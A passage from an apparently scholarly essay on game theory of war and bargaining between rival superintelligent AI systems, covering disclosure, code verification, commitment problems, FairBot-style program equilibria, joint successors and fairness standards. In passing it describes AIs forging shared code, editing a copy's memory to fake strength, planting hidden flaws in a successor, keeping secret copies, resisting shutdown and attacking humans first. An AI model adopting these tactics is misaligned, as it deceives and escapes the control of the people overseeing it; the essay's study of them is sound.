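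If B could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, ordinary disclosure would work. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that this may be difficult for a neural network without cleanly separated parts, because showing how it works could expose everything.

Their solution is conditional disclosure. B reveals its strength only if A has already bound itself to offer 70 and not exploit the weak point. A strong B then gets 70 instead of 60, and A gets 30 instead of the 20 it would get from war. If a B that proves nothing still gets only 20, A expects 67.5 from this arrangement when *q* is 0.25, slightly more than the 65 it expected from gambling. This assumes that A can bind itself.

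DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version. Each party submits a program that decides what to do and what to disclose based on the programs the others submit. If all the programs match the agreed set, they share their private information and carry out the deal. If one party submits a different program, the others withhold their information from it and punish it. Any feasible outcome can then be an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own program, as long as each party gets at least what it could secure while the others punish it. That includes every outcome meeting this condition that is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

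The assumptions are demanding. Nobody can disclose anything false, and promises about both actions and disclosure must be binding. The parties must also start from the same probabilities and share a source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are this transparent or this able to make commitments, and present the result as an ideal standard. The result shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the parties would choose it.

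A program that cooperates only with an exact match is also fragile, because a trivial difference in the other side's code would set off the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed one that judges the other programs by what they do. It has to simulate them, but they may be simulating it too, and the process could go on forever. Their program avoids this by occasionally cooperating without completing the checks. A program that cheats can exploit those occasions, but if they happen 1% of the time, it gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

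In his work on AI conflict, Clifton concludes that if agents can make conditional commitments but still don't disclose their private information, it must be because disclosure isn't feasible.

### Reading each other's code

Most directly, B could hand over its source code, so that A could run it and see which offers B would accept. Sceptics reply that the code could be a forgery, describing a cautious and honest system while a different one controls the weapons. Some of them think this problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because better systems make better fakes. They conclude that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war unless they are copies of the same program.

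That conclusion is too strong. In the example, even without evidence, A offers enough to guarantee peace if it already thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be strong. But the worry about forgery is reasonable. In the published version of *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton say that one obstacle is showing that the code a system shares is the code that governs its behaviour.

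A system can be more confident about code that it wrote itself or watched someone write. This could help two rivals trust a joint successor, since both could supervise its construction. Each rival would learn much less about what the other has hidden elsewhere.

Even genuine code might not reveal much. In the audits of language models described earlier, looking inside the models worked less well than the best ways of questioning them. A superintelligence would be much better at inspecting systems, but its rival would also be far more complicated than today's models. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated in advance.

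Sharing code creates another problem, because A might be able to read B's private information before disclosing its own. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for a system's strategy separate from the code that contains its private information.

They also suggest that each system could put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies could read each other's full code but couldn't act outside the box, and they would report only the decisions needed for the deal. In the weak-point example, A's copy could report that B was strong without saying where to attack it. If a copy tried to send out anything the other side's program had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. This wouldn't require judging who was right, so the two systems wouldn't need an arbitrator.

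They would still have to trust the box, and each might suspect the other of building in a secret way out. B could also control what its copy knew, for example by editing its memory so that it sincerely believed in an arsenal that didn't exist. A would therefore need to check B's hardware as well as its mind. A large datacentre would be easier to check for than a stolen password or an unknown flaw in A's software.

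### A small war instead of a large one

The mock war mentioned earlier would let the rivals compare their strength without reading each other's minds. They could agree in advance to accept the result of either a fight over a small part of their resources or a simulation of the whole war.

Suppose A and B fight over 1% of the prize, with the same odds as in a full war, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each side's losses from the fighting are only 0.1, a hundredth of those in a full war. Against a strong B, A gets about 30 on average instead of the 20 it expects from a full war, and B gets about 70 instead of 60. A weak B can't bluff, because the outcome depends on its real strength.

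A may still refuse. If *q* is 0.25, A expects about 60 from the small war but 65 from making a low offer and risking a full war. B could persuade A by giving it 7 units in advance. A would then expect about 67, a strong B about 63 and a weak B about 23, all more than they would expect under the low offer. B could make the same offer whether it was strong or weak, so the offer would not reveal B's strength.

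The arrangement depends on the small war having the same odds as the large one. A system with a large industrial base might lose a skirmish even though it would win a war lasting years. Either side could also send its best forces to the test and leave the rest of its territory weakly defended. A simulation would avoid the physical damage, but both sides would have to agree on how to build it and supply accurate information about their weapons, which brings back the problem of disclosure.

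B would also have to decide whether to use its secret weapons in the test. If the result is binding, B has no reason to save them. But if B suspects that A will ignore a result it doesn't like, B may hold back its best weapon for a real war, and the test will understate B's strength.

### Secrets that lose their value

Some advantages disappear once the other side knows about them. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew better than Russia did how much its own army had improved.

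According to Fearon, Japan was willing to compromise and might have got better terms if the Russians had known how strong it was. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said it was strong, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

A superintelligence that knew of a flaw in its rival's software would be in much the same position. If it demonstrated the flaw, the rival could repair it. The rival could promise a larger share in return for the demonstration, but hearing that there was something to demonstrate might prompt the rival to search its own software. The secret could also be a way to break supposedly binding promises, and then a promise would be a poor safeguard.

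Other facts may take too many resources to find out. Clifton imagines complex AI civilisations in the far future whose willingness to fight can't be described briefly. A rival might have to run resource-intensive simulations of what they would do in many different situations, and could still have trouble checking that the information it received was genuine.

In the example with *q* at 0.25, war happens a quarter of the time and destroys 20 units. Perfect knowledge of B's strength would prevent it, saving 5 units on average. If the inspection uses up more than 5 units, the two sides together do better without it, even though some of their meetings will then end in war.

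Early systems might also lack the time or skill to disclose what they know. Clifton points out that an AI may be able to start a destructive conflict before it can inspect a rival's workings or build a more transparent version of itself. If becoming transparent is slow and difficult, a system that attempts it could fall behind a rival that spends that time on weapons.

### How good does the checking have to be?

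Optimists argue that verification need only make a deal a better bet than war, and the original example shows how accurate it would have to be. Suppose *q* is 0.25 and a test identifies B's type correctly 90% of the time. If the result is "strong", the chance that B is strong rises to 75%, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so A offers 60 and there is no war. If the result is "weak", A makes the low offer, which leads to war only if the test has mistaken a strong B for a weak one. The overall risk of war falls from 25% to 2.5%.

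A test that is right 80% of the time doesn't reduce the risk of war, which stays at 25%. Even after a result of "strong", the chance that B is strong is only 57%, so A still makes the low offer. The test has to be right about 86% of the time before it changes A's offer, and that threshold depends on how damaging war would be.

| Cost of war to each side | A gambles if the chance that B is strong is below | Accuracy needed for A to act on the test |
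|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 67% | 86% |
| 20 | 50% | 75% |
| 30 | 40% | 67% |

The test also has to be this accurate when a weak B is doing its best to look strong. An inspection that works well on cooperative systems might do much worse on a superintelligence that would gain 40 units by appearing strong.

If a war would ruin both sides, fairly crude evidence could be enough to keep the peace. But in the contest for a galaxy described earlier, a war would destroy almost none of the prize. A would therefore make the low offer unless it was almost certain that B was strong, and only a nearly perfect test could make it that certain.

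## Could they bind themselves to a deal while power shifts?

Even if A and B have a perfect test and know everything about each other's strength, they could go to war if one of them is getting stronger. Suppose they will divide a prize of 100 tomorrow, and war costs each side 10 whenever it happens. A would win a war 70% of the time today, but only 30% of the time tomorrow.

If A attacks today, it can expect 70 − 10 = 60. If A waits, a war tomorrow will be worth 60 to B, so B will concede no more than 40. A therefore attacks, which leaves B with 20. Both would do better if B could bind itself today to give A 65 tomorrow, because B would keep 35. But A knows that tomorrow B can break its promise and offer 40 or less.

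The numbers are invented, but the problem is standard. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even when neither side has secrets. He adds that learning more about a rival can make war more likely. In the 1930s, British leaders weren't sure what Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident about his aims and concluded that they would rather fight than satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he didn't "see any way of accommodating" Hitler.

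### How large a shift it takes

War destroys 20 units in the example, so peace gives the two sides 20 more to share, which Powell calls the bargaining surplus. A's chance of winning falls by 40 points, a loss of 40 units that the surplus is too small to make up for. If A's chance fell only to 55%, B would be willing to concede up to 65 units tomorrow, so A would have a reason to wait.

B could also compensate A in advance. If B gave A 25 today and 40 tomorrow, A would have its 65 without needing to trust anyone. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this problem to a shortage of cash. A side can give away what it has now but can't commit to giving away what it will have later, so loans or outside aid can help keep the peace. Rival AI systems could transfer chips, which would also slow the shift in power because every chip B gives up today makes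 it weaker tomorrow.

In Powell's own model, the two sides divide an income again and again, and a war destroys a fraction *d* of all future income. Suppose A would win with probability *p* today, and its chance will soon fall by *Δ*. War today is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A. After the shift, war will be worth (1 − *p* + *Δ*)(1 − *d*) to B, so A can keep at most what is left over. If both sides are very patient, A prefers to fight today when

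*p*(1 − *d*) > 1 − (1 − *p* + *Δ*)(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *Δ* > *d*/(1 − *d*).

| Share of resources a war destroys | Fall in A's chance of winning that makes war today better |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 1 percentage point |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 25% | more than 33 points |
| 50% | no fall is large enough |

Patience makes the problem worse. To a system that plans for millions of years, a shift that takes a few months is practically instantaneous, because its gains in those months are a trivial part of the total. In the contest for a galaxy described earlier, where a war destroys almost nothing, almost any foreseeable shift would be large enough to cause this problem.

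Powell finds the same threshold in two other situations. One is the temptation to strike first, as in the earlier payoff matrix. A side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to attack first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war destroys a tenth of it, and each side has a 60% chance of winning if it strikes first but 40% if its rival does. Each side can then expect 54 from striking first (60% of the remaining 90), and no division of 100 gives both sides that much.

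The other is a dispute over something that affects who would win a war, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Giving up ground makes a side weaker, which invites further demands. Fearon found that the two sides can still avoid war if small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly, because the side making the demands can keep each one small enough that its rival would rather concede than fight. War becomes a risk when a single concession changes the odds sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might.

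Chips are this kind of prize for AI systems, which need them both to pursue their goals and to fight. A thousand chips out of a million would hardly change the odds of winning a fight, but the only factory that could make more of them might change those odds a lot.

Armed peace can also break down because it is expensive to maintain. Suppose two systems each have an income of 50 a year but must spend 15 of it on defence forever. If they fought a war that destroyed a fifth of all future income, the winner would have 80 a year and no rival to guard against. With an even chance of winning, each side can expect 40 a year from war but only 35 from the standoff. Both would much prefer to disarm and keep 50, but to do that they again need promises they can trust.

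Powell is unsure how often shifting power causes wars. The shifts have to be very large, and a side that expects to fall behind can often spend more on weapons to keep up. Some of the best statistical evidence is only distantly related to war. It comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power are more likely to make their policies hard to undo. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. A war between superintelligences might resolve it by leaving only one of them.

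### Rapid self-improvement

Goldstein applies the theory to a possible war between humanity and AIs of roughly human ability. He expects the AIs to gain power over time, since more data and computing power make them more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may help build better AIs. Knowing that the AIs could reopen any bargain later, humans might attack first, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The AIs might expect this and attack even earlier. A fast shift in power is especially dangerous because it leaves less time to rearm, find allies or negotiate.

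If both sides are AIs, only their relative growth matters. Two systems that both double in strength every month have the same odds at the end of the year as at the beginning. It may also be unclear which of them is rising. Suppose they are evenly matched today, but one of them will make a breakthrough tomorrow that gives it a 90% chance of winning, and each is equally likely to make it. After the usual loss of 10 from fighting, attacking today is worth 40 to either side. A war tomorrow will be worth either 80 or 0, which also averages 40, so neither side gains by attacking early.

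That changes once one system can see that it will fall behind. Suppose A has a capability of 100 that grows by 10% a week, and B has 90 that grows by 15%. If A's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability, it falls from 53% to 31% in 20 weeks. According to the table, A should attack now if war would destroy only a tenth of the resources, even though it is still ahead.

Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AIs can improve. He also points out that a dispute over whether AIs may improve themselves, or whether humans may keep an off-switch, has no obvious compromise, because any concession changes the balance of power. Two AIs could at least offer each other identical limits, but they would have trouble enforcing them, since a better algorithm is much easier to hide than a new datacentre.

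In Goldstein's analysis, a war might also escalate because the two sides can't agree on limits. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human armies have relied on obvious dividing lines, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. He doubts that humans and AIs would share enough of these. Two AIs might have more in common, since both would run in datacentres, and they could agree to spare each other's backups.

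### Programs that read each other

A promise can fail even if power isn't shifting. Suppose both sides know that A would conquer B in nine wars out of ten. They could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting, and let B keep its independence if it comes up ten. But A could attack anyway after losing the roll, which would cut B's overall chance of staying independent from 10% to 1%. A participant in an online discussion of AI bargaining used this example to argue that enforcing deals is harder than agreeing on them.

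Powell therefore treats fights over indivisible prizes as commitment problems. The same reasoning applies to the risk-loving systems described earlier, which would accept a lottery but no fixed split.

AI systems that can read each other's code might do better. In another prisoner's dilemma, two systems meet once. Each gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Now suppose each system chooses a program instead of an action, and each program reads the other before acting.

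The exact-match program mentioned earlier holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. If both systems choose it, they get 2 each. If A switches to a program that attacks, B's program detects the difference and attacks too, so A gets only 1. Neither side can gain by changing its program alone, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this concept in 2004, although other researchers had already described the exact-match program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an irrelevant comment in one copy would break the deal.

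*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It holds back if it can prove that the other program will hold back against it, and attacks if it can't. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's system of logic proves only true statements. But when two FairBots meet, each must prove that the other will hold back before it does so itself, and it isn't obvious that either will find a proof.

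They do, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a system of logic can prove that *if* a certain statement is provable, then it is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. It applies to the two FairBots as follows:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots hold back".
2. If this statement is provable, each FairBot can prove that the other will hold back, so both hold back and the statement is true.
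3. The system of logic can prove step 2, just by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the original statement.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and holds back.

The same argument doesn't lead them to attack each other, because FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation. The two programs don't have to be written in the same language or use exactly the same system of logic.

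FairBot also cooperates with a program that never attacks anyone, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by attacking. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but attacks the program that never attacks. If superintelligences reasoned like PrudentBot, being harmless would not protect anyone from them.

Real systems can't search for proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The paper also examines programs that get only partial information about each other. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and also led to more cooperation in a simulated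 population where the more successful programs spread.

These programs are only a few lines long, and proving anything comparable about a superintelligence could be far harder. Each side must also know that the code it reads is the code that controls the weapons (the verification problem discussed earlier), and that this code will stay in control. In the opening example, A could run a program that holds back today if it can prove that B will hand over 65 tomorrow. But B will have improved itself by then, and the proof is useless if the new version of B can delete the promise.

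### Building a joint successor

The rivals could avoid this problem by handing their power to a new system that neither controls. Clifton describes a successor whose goal is to act according to the treaty. B's growing strength would then stop threatening A, because B would have given it up. The plan has four steps, and each gives one side a chance to cheat.

First, the two systems agree on a design. Both need to understand it well, since a side that understands it better could later find ways to manipulate it.

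They then build it together. Either side could try to plant a hidden flaw, perhaps by tampering slightly with the training data. To reduce this risk, each side could inspect every stage of the work, and they could store the finished system so that neither can run or change it alone.

Next, they transfer their resources to the successor. Suppose each controls 50 units of hardware and expects the successor to be worth 50 to it. War would destroy a tenth of all the hardware and give the winner the rest, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of what the two still hold. If A goes first and hands over 20 units, B's chance rises to 62.5%. War is then worth about 56 to B, so B attacks. If A hands over only 10, B's chance rises to about 56% and war is worth 50, no better than the deal. The largest safe step equals the amount of hardware a war would destroy. If war would destroy very little,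 even tiny steps would be dangerous.

Simultaneous transfers are safer, particularly if the successor defends whichever side is attacked. After each side has handed over 10 units, the successor has 20. A side that attacks with its remaining 40 units then faces a combined 60, and can expect only 36 from a war. The danger is greatest at the start, when the successor is too weak to defend either side.

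Finally, the original systems shut down. A paperclip maximiser has no objection to being switched off if its successor will make just as many paperclips, though a system that values its own survival might refuse. Either side could keep a secret copy of itself. A copy with little hardware would be a small threat to a successor that controlled nearly everything, unless the copy knew about a hidden flaw in the successor.

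The rivals could also keep running and build only an enforcer, like the one proposed earlier for the great powers. The main danger is that whoever captured it would control everything, but Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that a jointly designed AI enforcer could be much harder to corrupt than a human one. Or the rivals could merge gradually, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in many cases, currencies, until each depends too heavily on the other to fight.

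### One system with two goals

A treaty can't cover every situation, so the rivals might want to give the successor a combined utility function. The standard way is to take a weighted sum,

*U* = *wU*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 and both utility functions run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If the successor can use lotteries, any plan that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other maximises a sum of this kind for some *w*.

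Choosing the weights is a separate problem, but even agreed weights can have surprising results. Suppose A wants paperclips and B wants pencils, both have linear returns, and A's weight is 0.6 to B's 0.4. Each unit of resources adds more to the weighted total as paperclips than as pencils, so the successor makes only paperclips and B gets nothing. If each side's utility were the square root of the resources devoted to its goal, A would get about 69% of the resources. Rivals who want a 60–40 split of resources should therefore write that split into the treaty instead of using 60 and 40 as the weights.

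The problem gets worse when the two sides have different beliefs. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that a powerful new energy source exists, and B thinks there is only a 20% chance. The successor could use the average, 50%, and divide everything evenly. With linear returns, each side would then expect 50 out of 100. But if the successor gives all the resources to A's goal when the energy source exists and to B's goal when it doesn't, each side expects 80 by its own estimate.

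As long as the original systems keep their different beliefs, any plan they can't both improve on must include bets like this. The successor's priorities will then shift towards whichever side made better predictions. The shift is less extreme if resources have diminishing returns. When utility is the logarithm of resources and the weights are equal, A gets 80% of the resources if the energy source exists and 20% if it doesn't.

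Once the answer is known, the loser may have almost nothing left and a strong reason to break the deal, so the successor has to be secure before the bet is settled. Each side might also lie about its beliefs to get better terms. A fixed split avoids both problems, but each side gives up what it expected to gain from the bet.

### Before they can bind themselves

The first superintelligences might be able to start a war before they can build a successor. Clifton's concern that a system might fall behind while it makes itself more transparent applies here too.

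Suppose two evenly matched systems could spend a year preparing for a deal that splits 100 units of resources equally. If only one prepares, its chance of winning a war during that year falls to 40%, and its rival's rises to 60%. If war would destroy a tenth of the resources, the rival can expect 54 units from attacking, more than the 50 it would get from the deal, so neither system can safely prepare alone. If war would destroy a fifth, attacking would yield only 48 on average, so preparing alone would be safe.

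Clifton warns that a modest improvement in systems' ability to bind themselves could lead to more conflict, because they might make more threats and then have to carry them out. This seems especially plausible early on, since an automatic trigger for retaliation is probably much easier to build than a system that can carry out a complicated treaty.

### Deals made in advance

The rivals could try to agree before anyone knows who will lead. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. If both countries value every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is as good to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000.

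Like home insurance, a deal makes most sense before the outcome is known. Its benefit shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win, and both sides accept an even split only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

For a system with linear returns, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than the even split. An early agreement therefore appeals much more to cautious systems or governments than to the maximisers in most predictions of war.

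Whoever pulls ahead will also want to break the agreement, and the parties are least able to stop that early on. One solution Forethought considers is for the two sides to grow at the same rate and retaliate against small violations. This works only if they can observe each other's growth, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences for a similar reason, to keep both nuclear powers vulnerable. But one side might develop a decisive technology in secret.

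They could also make a more modest deal and renegotiate later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But the stronger side can demand more when the deal expires, so both may race to be stronger by then.

Forethought still worries that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. It suggests letting a future AI model cancel a deal if the model finds that the terms were badly conceived. If the deal were between rivals, whichever had pulled ahead could use that clause to get out of it.

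Each side could also install AI-controlled systems that damage its own resources if it breaks the deal. In the opening example, B keeps 35 units if it honours its promise and 60 if it doesn't, so a device that would destroy 30 of B's units for breaking the promise is enough to make it believable. A would have to check that the device works and that B can't disable it, even after B becomes much more capable.

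## Would they agree on which deal to accept?

Even if A and B know each other's strength exactly and can bind themselves to any deal, they still have to pick one. In the first example, where war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, both would rather accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than fight. Suppose each side states the share it insists on without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise, they fight. If A expects B to ask for 35, A's best demand is 65. If B expects A to ask for 55, B's best demand is 45. Those demands add up to 110, so they fight even though both would have preferred a deal.

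Each side chose sensibly given what it expected, but neither has any basis in the example for those expectations. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 and gives A between 50 and 70 is an equilibrium, because neither side would gain by changing only its own demand. Neither rationality nor the ability to make binding promises helps them choose among these pairs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that players who want to settle on a particular deal may first have to agree on what would happen without one.

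They could keep talking, but the side more willing to compromise ends up with less, so each has a reason to look immovable. A system might even refuse a poor offer knowing that war will follow, because a firm policy of refusing such offers discourages others from making them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, argues that greater bargaining skill wouldn't remove this problem. Its paper *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* says that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of ending the Cuban missile crisis peacefully.

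### Two standards of fairness

A shared standard of fairness would solve the problem, and economists have proposed several. Suppose A and B can leave everything to A, leave everything to B, or run a joint project. Each side scores an option by how much it gains over fighting, on a scale where its best case is 100. With A's score first, leaving everything to A scores (100, 0), leaving everything to B scores (0, 100), and the joint project scores (60, 80). They can also hold a lottery between options, so the best attainable scores run in straight lines from (0, 100) through (60, 80) to (100, 0). If they can't agree, they fight and score (0, 0).

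John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the deal with the highest product of gains. Here that is the joint project, because its product is 60 × 80 = 4,800 and the product falls as you move away from it in either direction along the lines. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each side should get the same fraction of its best case. Both best cases are 100, so this rule selects the highest equal scores, about (66.7, 66.7). A and B can reach them with a lottery that has a 5/6 chance of the joint project and a 1/6 chance of leaving everything to A.

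If A insists on the 66.7 points it would get from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and B insists on the 80 it would get from the Nash solution, no deal satisfies both, because giving A 66.7 leaves B with at most 66.7. They could still reach a deal if A gave up 6.7 points and accepted 60, or if B gave up 13.3 and accepted 66.7. If neither does, both score 0.

Both sides have a reasonable position. Each solution treats identical parties identically, doesn't depend on the units used to measure utility, and leaves no way for one party to gain without the other losing. The argument for Nash's solution is that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the outcome. Suppose every deal that gives A more than 60 becomes impossible. The Nash solution is still (60, 80), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (50, 83.3), because A's best case is now 60. A could fairly object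 to getting less when the joint project is still available.

The case for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that better opportunities shouldn't hurt anyone. Suppose new joint projects extend the first line beyond (60, 80) to (100, 66.7). Whatever A gets, B can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (100, 66.7), so B loses 13.3 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rises to 75 for each side. No rule that meets the three shared conditions can pass both tests.

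The two solutions often agree. If both sides have linear returns and are dividing resources, both solutions choose the middle of the bargaining range, which is 60–40 in the first example. They diverge when the parties value resources differently. If A has linear returns, B's utility is the square root of its share, and both get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives A two-thirds of the resources and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 62%. A system might also use a cruder standard, such as the belief that everyone should get half. In the first example, it would offer A 50, which A values no more than war.

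### The race to commit first

Without a shared standard, a system can gain by committing itself before its rival does, like the agent described earlier that rewrote itself to refuse less than $80 out of $100. The usual model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. A driver should dare only if it is more than 5/6 sure that the other will swerve.

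Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that players in Chicken may refuse to cooperate out of greed but not out of fear, whereas players in the prisoner's dilemma have both motives. In Chicken, the first driver to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other sees it happen, but if both do so at once, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI systems could get into this kind of race. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to a threat that is already fixed, and will threaten anyone it expects to give in. It therefore wants to commit early, perhaps before it has thought much about game theory. In his example, two AIs rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks demanding more than the Nash solution is bullying, and the other thinks the same about the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.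 They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

Being first in this race depends on whether a system learns about its rival's commitment before making its own, not on which commits at the earlier date. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that can each build a successor bound to demand 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

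The ability to commit can leave both systems worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two systems are dividing 100. If neither commits, they split it evenly. If only one commits to demanding 60, the other accepts 40. If both commit, they fight a war that leaves each with 35 on average. Committing is worthwhile for either system as long as it thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that the other will commit too. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits two-thirds of the time, they fight in 44% of cases, and each ends up with about 43 on average, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

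DiGiovanni argues that making demands conditional might not prevent incompatible demands. If a system demanded 60 only when its rival hadn't made an incompatible demand, the rival would see this and demand more, so each system might still prefer an unconditional commitment.

To the objection that people rarely make such commitments, Kokotajlo replies that people mostly can't, whereas an AI can just alter its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and it was fortunate that she couldn't bind herself to do it. Another objection is that a superintelligence would be too clever to make a disastrous commitment. That may be true, but systems gain an advantage in the race by committing before they can reason well about this particular problem. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, and he doesn't claim that disastrous commitments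 are the default outcome.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a system could resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from causing a disaster.

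### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky has suggested a rule for dealing with a rival who has a different idea of fairness. The rule is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who accepts any offer will be offered $1, but one who refuses anything below $5 gets nothing whenever the proposer honestly thinks $4 is fair.

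Under Yudkowsky's rule, a player who thinks 5:5 is fair accepts a 6:4 split with a probability slightly under 5/6. The proposer then gains slightly under $5 on average, which is less than an even split would give. *Ultimatum Game* uses an acceptance rate of 83% for this case, which gives the proposer $4.98 on average and the other player $3.32. For a 7:3 split, the probability of acceptance is below 5/7 by a slightly larger margin.

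Suppose A thinks (66.7, 66.7) is fair and B offers the joint project, which scores (60, 80). A should accept with a probability just under 83%, so that B expects slightly less than the 66.7 A considers fair. If A instead offers (66.7, 66.7) and B thinks (60, 80) is fair, B should accept with a probability just under 90%. Although they disagree only mildly, following the rule would lead them to war between 10% and 17% of the time. That risk is tolerable when the worst outcome is losing $10, but not when it is the destruction of both sides.

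An earlier version of the idea doesn't involve chance. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. For example, A could accept (60, 66), where the two sides deliberately throw away 14 points B could have had. B gains nothing from a self-serving view of fairness, and the two sides don't fight. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises this by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

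Stuart Armstrong suggested a solution in which each side decides only what the other deserves. If B thinks A deserves 60 and A thinks B deserves 66.7, A gets 60 and B gets 66.7. Neither can gain by exaggerating its own share, because its opinion affects only the other's payoff. But for the same reason, a slightly spiteful system could say its rival deserved nothing without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version discourages this by making a system that shortchanges its rival do a little worse too.

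Both proposals need the two sides to start with roughly similar ideas of fairness. If A and B each thought it deserved 95 points, A would think B deserved only 10 and would accept B's offer of (15, 95) less than 11% of the time. Yudkowsky takes the fair point as given, and *Ultimatum Game* says nobody has derived a formal solution from scratch in any plausible system.

The rule also works best if the proposer knows about it in advance. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about using the rule in ordinary life, imagined a proposer who had locked in an offer of 20% before learning who the other player was. Refusing might deter future proposers, but it can't improve that offer. DiGiovanni made a similar point to a commenter who expected smart agents to solve the whole problem this way, because nobody gains by threatening a system known to follow such a rule. He replied that a rival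 might already have committed itself while expecting the system to follow some other policy.

Finally, both sides need to trust the random draw. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author gave his boss a list of the probabilities that he would quit after each possible performance rating, then rolled a ten-sided die in private. His boss took his word for the result. Two superintelligences on the brink of war would want a source of random numbers that neither could rig.

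### Keeping the bargaining and shrinking the damage

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2022 that the parties could reduce the damage from their disagreement about fairness without resolving it. Their proposal, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. The table shows Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, which uses the game of Chicken described above.

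| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

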